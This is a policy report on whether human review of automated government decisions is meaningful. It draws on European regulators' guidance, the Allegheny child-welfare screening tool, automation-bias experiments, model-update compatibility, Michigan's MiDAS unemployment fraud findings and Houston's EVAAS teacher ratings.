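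In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS instead considers oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. A reviewer could meet all five of the ICO's criteria without improving the decisions. The EDPS also recommends a presumption of automation wherever reviewers rely heavily on the system's recommendations, which means the agency should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and organise its oversight accordingly. The EDPS offers this as good practice and expressly not as legal interpretation, and it supervises the EU's own institutions, not national benefits agencies.

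The Dutch authority's July 2025 guidance covers people, technology, process and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. This is broader than the ICO's criterion, which refers to the factors the decision was based on. If an updated filter drops a claimant's handwritten letter, a UK reviewer who checks everything the system used would never see it, while a Dutch reviewer who follows the guidance should look in the original file.

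### Evidence to ask for

Auditors can turn these tests into requests for specific evidence. Some of it remains valid after an update and some does not.

| Evidence | Who calls for it | How an auditor can test it | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | All three regulators | Ask a caseworker to change the result of a test claim, and check how managers responded to past overrides | Stale if permissions or the override function changed; a written delegation of authority may still be valid |
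| Time per case | Dutch authority and EDPS | Compare the time between opening and confirming a case with the length of its file | Stale if the new version changes the amount or difficulty of reading |
| Information shown | All three regulators | Recreate the reviewer's screen for a past case and compare it with the original file | Stale if filters, summaries or the screen changed |
| Training | All three regulators | Check whether it covers the known errors of the version in use | Stale if the new version makes different errors |
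| Override records | Dutch authority and EDPS | Calculate rates separately for favourable and unfavourable recommendations, and read the reasons | Old rates describe only the old version |

The EDPS checklist is the most specific about workload. It suggests a maximum quota for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and two independent reviewers for decisions with legal effects. It also suggests recording how often the reviewers disagree with each other. If they never disagree, either before or after an update, the second review may not add much.

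A vendor's assurance is weak evidence on any of these points. In its advertising report, the ICO warns organisations that depend on suppliers not to rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. The same caution makes sense for an agency whose vendor describes a product as "human in the loop".

None of the three regulators appears to require that this evidence be renewed after an update. The EDPS comes closest with a checklist that calls for reassessing the oversight procedure, but the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment and expressly not a test of compliance. The summary of the Dutch guidance mentions continuous monitoring and override rates but no new test when the system changes. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider?* (2026) recommends manually reviewing a sample of automated decisions and lists retraining or updating the model among the ways to correct faults. It does not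 tell agencies to check whether reviewers can cope with the corrected model.

More generally, Article 35 of the GDPR requires an agency to review its data-protection impact assessment at least when the risk of the processing changes. An update that makes errors harder to spot arguably changes the risk, but the agency would have to test its reviewers to find out whether an update had this effect.

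### Can an update automate decisions by accident?

An update to the AI can make decisions solely automated by changing which cases reach a person. Yorke's experiment showed that an unchanged review rule can end up sending almost no cases to a person. Under the ICO's draft, every decision that no longer reached a caseworker would be solely automated, even though nobody at the agency had chosen to automate it.

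A change is harder to classify when every case still reaches a caseworker but the caseworkers defer to the model more. For example, the new model might write more confident explanations, or be right so often that they stop checking.

There is a good case that such decisions can become solely automated. The UK definition depends on how the decision is taken and does not mention what the agency intended. The ICO took a similar view under the old law, saying in 2019 that decisions might effectively be solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The EDPS likewise considers a process equivalent to an automated one if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. In SCHUFA, the CJEU declined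 to treat the formal division of roles between the credit agency and the bank as decisive.

The EDPS gives the example of a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's risk rating. Observers worried that the tool had become the decision-maker in practice, but the EDPS reports no legal finding that the decisions were solely automated.

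On the other hand, the word "solely" seems to set a high bar. A caseworker who reads the file and agrees with a persuasive recommendation has still taken part in the decision if they had the power to disagree. People who defer to doctors or senior colleagues are still seen as making decisions. The law would also become unpredictable if the status of a decision depended on how attentive the caseworker was. An agency could go from operating lawfully to operating unlawfully without being able to tell when. SCHUFA offers limited help here because the court was closing a gap between two separate companies.

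The two positions are easier to reconcile if auditors distinguish reviewers who have stopped assessing cases from those who assess them badly. In the invented example below, three offices receive the same update. Before the update, each office overrode 6% of recommendations, opened 90% of files, spent a median of eight minutes on a case and caught 40 of 50 planted errors.

| After the update | Office A | Office B | Office C |
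|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Files opened | 90% | 90% | 12% |
| Median time per case | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Planted errors caught, of 50 | 41 | 15 | 4 |

All three offices have the same override rate. In Office A, the new model probably makes fewer mistakes, and the caseworkers are as good as before at finding them. Office C has largely stopped reviewing, so most of its decisions look solely automated. Office B is harder to classify because its caseworkers still do the work but miss most of the new model's errors. They probably fail the ICO's criterion on understanding the system's limits, and by the EDPS's definition they may not be adding much. Their review could fairly be called inadequate, but describing their decisions as solely automated would stretch the term.

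These figures describe groups, but the law applies to each person's decision. In Office C, the audit trail can help distinguish a claimant whose file a caseworker read for ten minutes from one whose refusal took 20 seconds. It can't do this in Office B, where good and bad reviews leave the same record. An auditor there can report that the control has weakened but can't identify the claimants whose cases were poorly reviewed.

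If decisions have become solely automated, an EU agency needs a law that authorises them. Without one, it can't make the earlier refusals lawful by improving its procedure afterwards. In the UK, the more common fault would be missing safeguards, because the refusal letters would not have told people they could obtain human intervention. An agency that refuses 300 claims a week and discovers the problem after 12 weeks may have to contact 3,600 people.

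A UK agency could guard against this by offering the safeguards to everyone it refuses, including people whose cases a caseworker has reviewed. The cost would depend on how many people used them. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives agencies one month to respond to a request, or up to three months for complex ones. Anthropic's 60 days' notice is shorter than the three-month limit, so the model could be retired while a complex request is pending. The reviewer could still decide the claim afresh without the old model, using the original documents and any new evidence. But the agency would need the old model, or good records of it, to explain why it originally refused the claim.

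## Whether reviewers notice when the system changes: Allegheny County and the experiments

An audit trail can show that a caseworker spent ten minutes on a file, but not whether the caseworker would have noticed a wrong recommendation. Finding that out requires looking at how reviewers decided cases in which the system was known to be wrong. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created such cases when its child-welfare software showed wrong scores to hotline staff.

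### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the county, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. Since August 2016 the screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that turns county records, such as earlier reports and time in jail, into a risk score from 1 to 20. The first version made two predictions for each child: whether the child would be placed outside the home, and whether someone would report the child again. The screener saw only the highest of these scores. If any child scored 18 or more for placement, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", but the screener could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

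The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of the real figures. If a parent had three earlier reports, for example, the model might have counted none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Most differences were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

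The study covers 11,802 reports and compares decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool launched, with decisions from the 17 months after. It leaves out reports without a score and those where the screener had no choice, such as allegations of sexual abuse, which the county must investigate.

The tool clearly influenced which reports the screeners investigated. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but among reports that should have had the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They did not follow the label blindly. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried it, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

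The screeners did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the screeners had picked out families who needed help.

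Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The screeners avoided many omission errors but still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up with more robust statistics, found a slight automation bias in cases where closing a report required a supervisor's approval.

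These results don't prove that anyone noticed the fault. A screener who hears a caller describe a dangerous home will probably open an investigation whatever the score, correcting the error without detecting it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have detected the fault if the screen had displayed the figures behind each score, which implies that they did not. The review protected some families, but the county doesn't seem to have learned from it that its software was broken.

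*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone examines results from many cases over days or weeks and repairs the system. A screener could correct the score for one family, but somebody had to compare the model's inputs with the county's records to find the zeros.

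The screeners also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They heard the call or had its details, and they could open the county's records, where the earlier reports were still visible. A caseworker who sees only a machine-written summary of a claim would have much less information. The screeners had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed, and the study does not show whether people hired after 2016 would do as well.

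The "correct" score is also only what the model would have predicted from the right data, and it may still be wrong about the child. Wrongly labelled families were lower-risk on average, so a screener who weighed both the call and the label would investigate fewer of them without suspecting an error. The study pools all 17 months, so it can't show whether the screeners got better or worse at correcting scores. According to slides published by the University of Illinois, the county fixed bugs in November 2016, but the slides don't identify them. Without a change log, an outsider can't tell how long the fault lasted.

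### A second version under the same name

The county replaced the model in late 2018 but kept the name and the 20-point scale. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes what changed.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the score predicts | The higher of two risks: placement outside the home, or another report | Placement outside the home only |
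| Data | Includes public benefits and detailed mental-health records, but not the allegation itself | Adds birth records and the allegation, and drops public benefits and most mental-health details |
| High-risk reports | A supervisor must approve a decision not to investigate | Investigation is the default, and a supervisor must justify an override in writing |
| Low-risk reports | No recommendation | If all the children are 12 or older, the screen recommends closing the report |
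| What the screener sees | A score for every family, plus the "mandatory screen-in" label on some reports | A label instead of a score for the high-risk and low-risk groups, and a score for everyone else |

The researchers give an example of how the first version combined its predictions. One child in a family scores 12 for placement and 15 for another report, and a younger sibling scores 7 and 11. The screener sees 15, the highest of the four. If the second version gave the children the same placement scores, the screener would see 12, and the family would look safer although nothing about it had changed.

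The county dropped the prediction of further reports partly because its high scores made less and less sense to the screeners as cases to investigate. Some of these scores may have reflected custody disputes, in which people call the hotline repeatedly about the same issue. So the screeners did notice a weakness in the model, but they could see it in case after case over two years, whereas the zeros affected scattered cases and left nothing unusual on the screen.

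There is less evidence about how staff adapted to the second version. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), earlier research found that screeners received little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable and made a shared game of learning how it behaved. Anything screeners learn this way may be out of date after the next release.

Slides from a January 2020 webinar by APHSA (2020), an association of US human-services agencies, report "more concurrence" between staff and the score. The scores may have improved, or staff may have questioned them less. An evaluation published by Allegheny County (2023) found that screeners became substantially more likely to investigate reports the new model classed as high-risk. But among reports where staff could choose whether to investigate, the share of investigated children whom the county accepted for services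 fell by eight percentage points.

This pattern would appear if staff followed a weaker signal more closely, but it could also have other causes. The county changed its policies at the same time, and acceptance also fell after the more serious reports, where the law leaves screeners no choice. According to the evaluation, the policy changes may therefore account for at least part of the fall.

An auditor shouldn't apply the 57% figure to the second version, because the model, its data, the display and the effort needed to disagree all changed together. The written justification also adds work at the point where Fogliato and colleagues had found automation bias, so screeners might well override fewer wrong labels than before. Allegheny County's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use but doesn't specify the version.

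### Forty-one policies and little evidence

Allegheny's screeners did better than most research would predict. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive and Allegheny County's own documents, emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

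Green argues that all of them assume an ability that people mostly lack. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges often reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and tend to be harsher when the defendant is Black. Automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Explanations of an output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

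The second part of the argument is that officials who believe a reviewer will catch the errors may approve a system they would otherwise reject, and the reviewer takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators.

Green mentions the Allegheny study as a contrary finding but gives it little weight. Some of the opposing evidence comes from simulated decisions by students and members of the public, who had no professional experience. Inexperience can't fully explain the conflicting results, because judges have experience and know far more about a defendant than the algorithm's inputs contain. Better information seems to help only if people use it to correct the algorithm's errors without adding their own.

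Green wants agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, instead of relying on individual reviewers, and to use the system only after public review and approval. This would clearly improve on a policy that only says a human decides. But the evidence would come from people working with the version in use during the tests. Unless the agency had to repeat the tests after an update, its approved procedure could no longer work.

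### An experiment in hiring and lending

European Commission researchers tested reviewers under more controlled conditions. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) announced the full results that January.

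The researchers first had 528 members of the public do two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models, whose inputs included gender and nationality, favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out both.

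Each professional then chose one person from each of 12 pairs, as if hiring or lending, and was paid according to how a person they chose had actually performed. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one.

Few participants deferred to the AI. Even when it graded one candidate clearly higher, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following it. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names only automation bias, a choice that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines.

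Yet the AI changed who was chosen. Without it, the professionals favoured women. With a fair model that preference disappeared, and with a generic model it turned into a preference for men. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians. An auditor who saw reviewers depart from the recommendation in nearly half of all cases would probably conclude that they were exercising independent judgment, even though the AI's bias still affected their choices.

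The professionals also followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones, even though the researchers had told them that relying on a generic model might lead them to discriminate. Money may explain some of this, because the professionals earned more if they chose well and the generic models were more accurate in the researchers' own checks (about 91% compared with 85%). The 13 professionals interviewed afterward tended to put their employer's interests first and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

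Choosing someone to add up numbers is very different from deciding a disability claim, and the experiment tested whether people resist a biased model, not whether they can find a factual mistake. Each professional also worked under only one condition, so nobody got used to a fair model and then had it replaced with a generic one.

### When people catch errors

According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the overseer can do something effective about them. Allegheny's screeners met all three conditions to some degree. The missing history was still in the county's records, the screeners had experience judging reports, and they could open an investigation despite a low score. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had the power to disagree but got no feedback on whether their choices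 were right.

An update can remove any of these conditions. If a benefits system starts to summarise payslips instead of displaying them, a wrong income figure becomes harder to detect. Staff may not have learned to check for new kinds of error, and they may let an error pass if an override now takes extra steps.

De-Arteaga and colleagues review research linking automation bias to complex tasks and time pressure. In that research, the bias decreases when people have to answer for their decisions, and people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat the same mistake. Relying on it less is sensible until an update corrects the mistake. After that, the same people may keep rejecting good recommendations, and they will have no particular reason to look for new mistakes the update introduced.

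### Compatibility: where the new errors fall

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem directly. They found that an update could make an AI more accurate and still make the person and the AI perform worse together, because the new errors came where the person had learned to trust it. They proposed measuring how compatible an update is with what users have learned:

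Compatibility = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that the old model got right)

Suppose an old model gets 800 of 1,000 claims right and its replacement gets 900 right, but the new model gets 60 of those 800 wrong. Compatibility is then 740/800, or 92.5%. The other 40 of the new model's 100 errors are on claims that the old model also got wrong.

In this invented continuation, the caseworkers know the old model's weak spots and catch 80% of the errors there, but only 10% of errors in the kinds of claim where the old model was reliable.

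| Per 1,000 claims | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the old weak spots | 200 | 40 |
| Errors where the old model was right | 0 | 60 |
| Errors that caseworkers catch | 160 | 38 |
| Errors that reach claimants | 40 | 62 |

The number of errors halves, but the number that reach claimants rises by more than half because caseworkers catch only 38% of errors, down from 80%. They are no less skilled or careful than before. If the agency had measured the 80% with planted test cases in the spring, the figure would have been accurate then but a bad guide to the autumn.

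The compatibility percentage doesn't show which cases have the new errors, so the agency needs to see the list of cases too. If the 60 errors are scattered at random, caseworkers will find it hard to learn a new pattern. If all 60 involve self-employed people, a short warning could help a lot, but the update has also put that group at a particular disadvantage.

Calculating this measure requires a set of past claims with known correct answers and the old model's output for each. If the agency saved those outputs, it can calculate the measure even after the vendor retires the old model. The measure works less well when an update changes what the system predicts, as Allegheny's did. The first version predicted whether a family would be reported again, and the second predicted something else, so a correct prediction from the first has no equivalent in the second.

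Bansal and colleagues also showed that developers can train a new model to avoid errors that the old one did not make, though this sometimes reduces overall accuracy. Whether this is worthwhile is partly an ethical question. In the example, the update gets 60 claims wrong that the old model got right, and corrects 160 that the old model got wrong. If an agency rejected the update to protect the 60, caseworkers would have to catch the 160 errors themselves, and they would miss some. It seems better to accept the update, tell the caseworkers which claims the model now handles less reliably, and retest the caseworkers.

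### Telling users only about larger changes

The caseworkers would need to know what had changed, and they can't work that out from the output. This problem is called update opacity, and Ferrario and Hatherley (*Update Opacity*, 2026) describe three ways it can arise. The information may not exist, because nobody kept it. It may be in a technical document that the user never sees. Or the user may have it but find it too technical to apply. A caseworker learns little from hearing that the vendor retrained the model on newer data.

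The paper rejects telling users about every update, because they would soon stop reading the notices. Its alternative is a threshold. The vendor chooses several measures of how the system behaves, such as accuracy, stability for different groups and the effectiveness of human oversight, and records their values at launch. After each update it measures them again and calculates how far they have moved. If a measure crosses a limit that threatens compliance, the vendor must do more than tell users, and may have to withdraw the update or repeat the assessment. For smaller changes, the rule is:

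If distance(launch, now) > ε, tell the users.

Here ε is the threshold. In the simplest version, the distance is the sum of the changes in all the measures. Suppose a benefits system's accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, its overall refusal rate stays at 30%, and its refusal rate for self-employed people rises from 20% to 29%. The distance is 1 + 0 + 9 = 10 points, so the caseworkers get a notice if the threshold is 8 but not if it is 12. If nobody had measured self-employed people separately, the distance would be 1 and the update would look trivial.

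Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the idea with a hospital system that recommends where to treat stroke patients. After new scanner software changes the images, the vendor retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients. Under the proposal, doctors would see a short banner saying that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ, with a link to a summary. Managers and auditors would get fuller records, and the hospital would acknowledge receipt.

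The acknowledgement matters if something goes wrong. Suppose that four days after the update, a doctor who doesn't know about it wrongly keeps a patient at the local hospital. The vendor can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at launch, but nobody can show that the doctor knew what had changed. A dated notice would settle that. If the vendor had judged the update too small for a notice, it would have to answer for that judgment.

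The rule is weak because it compares every version only with the one at launch. If an update raises the refusal rate for self-employed people to 29% and the next one returns it to 20%, the distance from launch falls back to almost nothing. Caseworkers then get no notice of the second change, though they may have spent six months adjusting to the higher rate. Comparing each version only with the previous one would miss a slow drift, so the vendor should make both comparisons.

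A notice may also be less effective than its designers hope. Despite a plain warning about the generic models, the professionals in the Commission's experiment followed them as readily as the fair ones. But the warning was general, and the professionals had money at stake. A banner that names the affected claims and appears only on those files might work better, but the agency would have to test it.

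The paper doesn't specify who should set the threshold. It says that the right measures and limits depend on the setting and must be justified and documented in the system's conformity assessment. For most benefits systems under the AI Act, that would leave the decision to the vendor. A vendor has reasons to set the threshold high, since each notice can lead to questions and perhaps a demand for new tests. The vendor also doesn't know which claims an agency's caseworkers have stopped checking closely.

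The agency knows more about its caseworkers but is similarly tempted, because a notice may oblige it to retrain staff or slow its work. A regulator would be more independent. It could hardly choose a number for every system, but it could require vendors to measure certain groups separately, such as disabled or self-employed claimants, so that nobody can hide a large change for a few people in a small average change.

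The agency seems best placed to choose the threshold, if it uses evidence from its own reviewers. It could start with a low threshold, test the caseworkers after each notice, and raise the threshold only if updates of a given size repeatedly leave their detection rate unchanged. The vendor would still send measurements for every update, and an auditor could retest reviewers after some of the updates they weren't told about to see whether the threshold was too high.

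## Michigan and Houston: what review after the decision could and could not repair

If a caseworker misses an error, the person it harms can still appeal or sue. Two American cases show how much appeals and lawsuits can repair. Michigan reversed tens of thousands of fraud findings from a vendor-built system for unemployment benefits. A Houston school district pushed out teachers because of scores that neither they nor the district could check.

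### How Michigan's system found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Fast Enterprises designed the platform, and another contractor, CSG Government Solutions, managed the project. Staff had been reluctant to find people guilty of fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive, and CSG recommended automation to overcome that reluctance. The most detailed account of the system is in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan on whether claimants could sue as a group.

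Under Michigan law, a claimant commits fraud only by intentionally misstating or omitting information and thereby causing an overpayment. MiDAS had no way to assess intent. It compared claims with employers' quarterly wage reports, and if an employer gave no weekly figures, MiDAS spread the wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would assign $500 in wages to each week of the quarter, so she would seem to have been working while she claimed benefits.

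The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked whether they had intentionally given false information and listed eight possible reasons for believing they were entitled to benefits. Anyone who chose "I needed the money" got a fraud finding, even if they had denied any intent to deceive. So did anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. MiDAS looked back six years, so many questionnaires went to people who no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. The email alerts did not mention fraud, and the system kept sending letters to addresses after earlier ones had been returned.

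After a finding, MiDAS issued two notices with the same title and form number, and neither mentioned the other. It also sent a list of what the claimant owed, including interest of 1% a month and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, the state could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

### What staff did

The claimants who sued argued at first that the agency hardly ever used human review, but later dropped this claim and argued that the review was cursory. Staff could open a case, enter a paper reply or make the fraud finding themselves. For each stage, MiDAS recorded either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant that the system had acted.

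This log showed who had moved a case forward but not what they had considered. Employees who made findings used the same if-then rules as the computer, so an employee's name beside a finding is poor evidence that the employee had thought about intent. The log also didn't reliably show who had decided a case. In December 2014 an employee opened fraud cases against a claimant, Hyon Pak, and the log lists "batch" as closing them about four hours later. One employee testified that she saw no sign of automation in the file, and another swore that she had decided the cases herself.

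### What the re-examination found

The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. In February 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to re-examine findings from the automated period. It reported the results that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The last column and the totals below are calculated from its figures.

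| How the agency originally made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

These figures leave out 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken through the appeals process. Including them brings the total to 67,739 cases, one fewer than the 67,740 in a state spreadsheet that the federal court used. The court described the 67,740 as individuals, but the agency counted 49,910 people, some with more than one case.

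Some accounts cite a higher error rate of 93%. According to the Associated Press (2017), that figure comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 computer-only cases, so it does not contradict the 85% for the larger group.

The error rate in the table is half as high for the cases investigators handled, but the agency had not assigned those cases at random, so the investigators may not have caused the difference. The agency may have sent them cases with more evidence, or fewer cases in which the claimant had not replied, and the re-examination overturned every finding that rested on a missing reply. The standard had also changed. The agency attributed 72% of the reversals in its interim report on the cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), to wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department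 of Labor had since disallowed.

The 44% figure is still damning. The investigators were working with a faulty rule, and their involvement did not make the findings reliable. The Associated Press reported that Michigan then passed a law barring the agency from finding fraud without human verification. The law would have helped much less if the agency had kept averaging wages.

It is uncertain how many findings the computer made alone. The agency put the share at 64% of the re-examined findings, but the federal court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of findings were potentially "auto-adjudicated" in the sense used in the Zynda lawsuit. An auditor comparing automated and human decisions should therefore define human involvement by specific acts, such as opening the wage records, before counting cases.

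The agency said that most reversed cases involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. But the penalty was often the larger part of the debt. The agency charged Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the federal case is named, $7,095 for the alleged overpayment and $28,380 as a penalty.

Comparable evidence from other US benefits programmes is scarce. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide for agencies and advocates, found little research on what human oversight of AI should look like in practice, and say existing studies don't establish which techniques suit benefits decisions or how to train reviewers. Their recommendations, such as giving reviewers enough time and authority and involving benefit recipients from the design stage, draw on experience and a workshop as well as research. They define oversight as actual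 power to monitor, modify, suspend or end a system's use. The head of Michigan's collections unit did not have that power. She could not stop collection, according to a 2021 ruling by the same federal court, also called *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

### Nearly eight years from finding to settlement

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes what happened to two claimants. The dates come partly from their own allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage.

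| | Grant Bauserman | Teddy Broe |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's finding | 3 December 2014 | 15 July 2014 |
| Protest | On time, through the agency's website | April 2015, after the deadline |
| State takes tax refund | 16 June 2015 | May 2015 |
| Agency reverses its finding | 30 September 2015 | 4 November 2015 |

The agency said Bauserman owed $19,910. He protested within the deadline, but the hearings office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his refund before reviewing his evidence. It later declared its findings void and returned the money. Broe said he missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he no longer used. The agency rejected his appeal as late, then reconsidered.

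Bauserman sued in September 2015, and the courts spent years deciding whether his suit could proceed. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that he had filed too late. In 2019 the state supreme court held that the time limit ran from the day the state took a claimant's property, which made his claim and Broe's timely. A third claimant, Karl Williams, lost his claim because he had missed even that deadline. In July 2022 the supreme court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of this kind. The state settled a class action over the system for $20 million that autumn, according to Bridge Michigan.

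By then the agency had long since refunded the money it took. In August 2017 it put refunds at more than $20.8 million. In the interim count of cases with staff involvement, it owed a refund in only 13% of the reversals, often because it had never collected the penalty. People who had never paid the penalty received no refund, though they had spent years with a large debt and an accusation of fraud.

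A refund could not undo some of the consequences. Cahoo filed for bankruptcy in September 2016. In January 2017 the agency went to court to stop the bankruptcy from discharging her debt, and about a month later it reversed the fraud finding behind that debt. Nobody has established that the debt caused the bankruptcy, but the reversal came too late to affect her decision to file. The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's notices to an address she had left, and it took $5,983.71 from her tax refund and wages. In October 2016 it reconsidered her case and mailed her the result, which came back undelivered. In April 2017, while bankrupt, she signed an agreement admitting fraud and promising to pay $6,793.70.

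The claimants also failed to hold two of the agency's supervisors liable. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court granted the supervisors immunity because the agency had sent these claimants notices and offered several levels of appeal before it took any money, and no earlier case had clearly made this unlawful. The right to appeal had done little for the claimants, but it helped to protect the supervisors. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

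### Houston's secret scores

The Houston school district began rating teachers with a "value-added" model in the 2011–12 school year. The model, EVAAS, belonged to the software company SAS. It compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average. In simplified form, the rating depended on

index = teacher's score / standard error

where the standard error measures the uncertainty in the score. An index below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five groups. With a standard error of 1.5, a score of −2.985 gives −1.99 and a score of −3.015 gives −2.01, so a difference of 0.03 could move a teacher into the group that the district wanted to remove. The district's goal was to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

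The district never checked the scores. SAS withheld its method from both the district and the teachers as a trade secret. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher would. The district acknowledged that mistakes could occur. But to correct one score, it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could have changed every other teacher's report.

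The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered whether the district had violated their right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the government takes someone's property. For most of the teachers, a job under contract counted as property.

The court reasoned that the district had to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Texas law gave teachers a hearing, a representative and the right to question witnesses, but none of this helps someone who can't find out whether the calculation is right. The court relied on an earlier case in which a higher court ruled for two air traffic controllers dismissed over drug tests, because their urine samples had been destroyed and could not be retested. The Texas court thought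 the teachers were even less able to check their results, because anyone with a sample can repeat a drug test, but nobody outside SAS could recalculate the scores.

The district replied that a hearing officer could treat the score as one factor among several. The court did not believe an officer would feel free to ignore the number the district itself used to define ineffective teachers. SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers.

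The decision is narrower than its language suggests. The court refused to end the due-process claim before trial, but it did not find that any teacher's score was wrong or order SAS to disclose anything. It rejected the claim that using the scores was irrational, because the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. It also dismissed the claims that the system was too vague and treated teachers unequally. Education Week (2017) reported that the parties settled in October 2017, without a trial. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel on teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 in legal costs. Because the case settled, no higher court ruled on whether an agency may rely on a score it cannot reproduce.

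### Why appeals leave errors in place

Few people appeal. In Michigan, claimants appealed about 7% of the fraud cases. The agency later reversed some 44,100 findings that nobody had appealed, about nine times the number of appealed cases. In Houston, the union identified 12 members whose contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or accepted other posts without going through the dismissal procedure.

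Appeal results are a bad measure of a system's accuracy because people who appeal probably have better cases, or better advice, than those who don't. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor for the finding that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud charge, and presents this as a 92% error rate.

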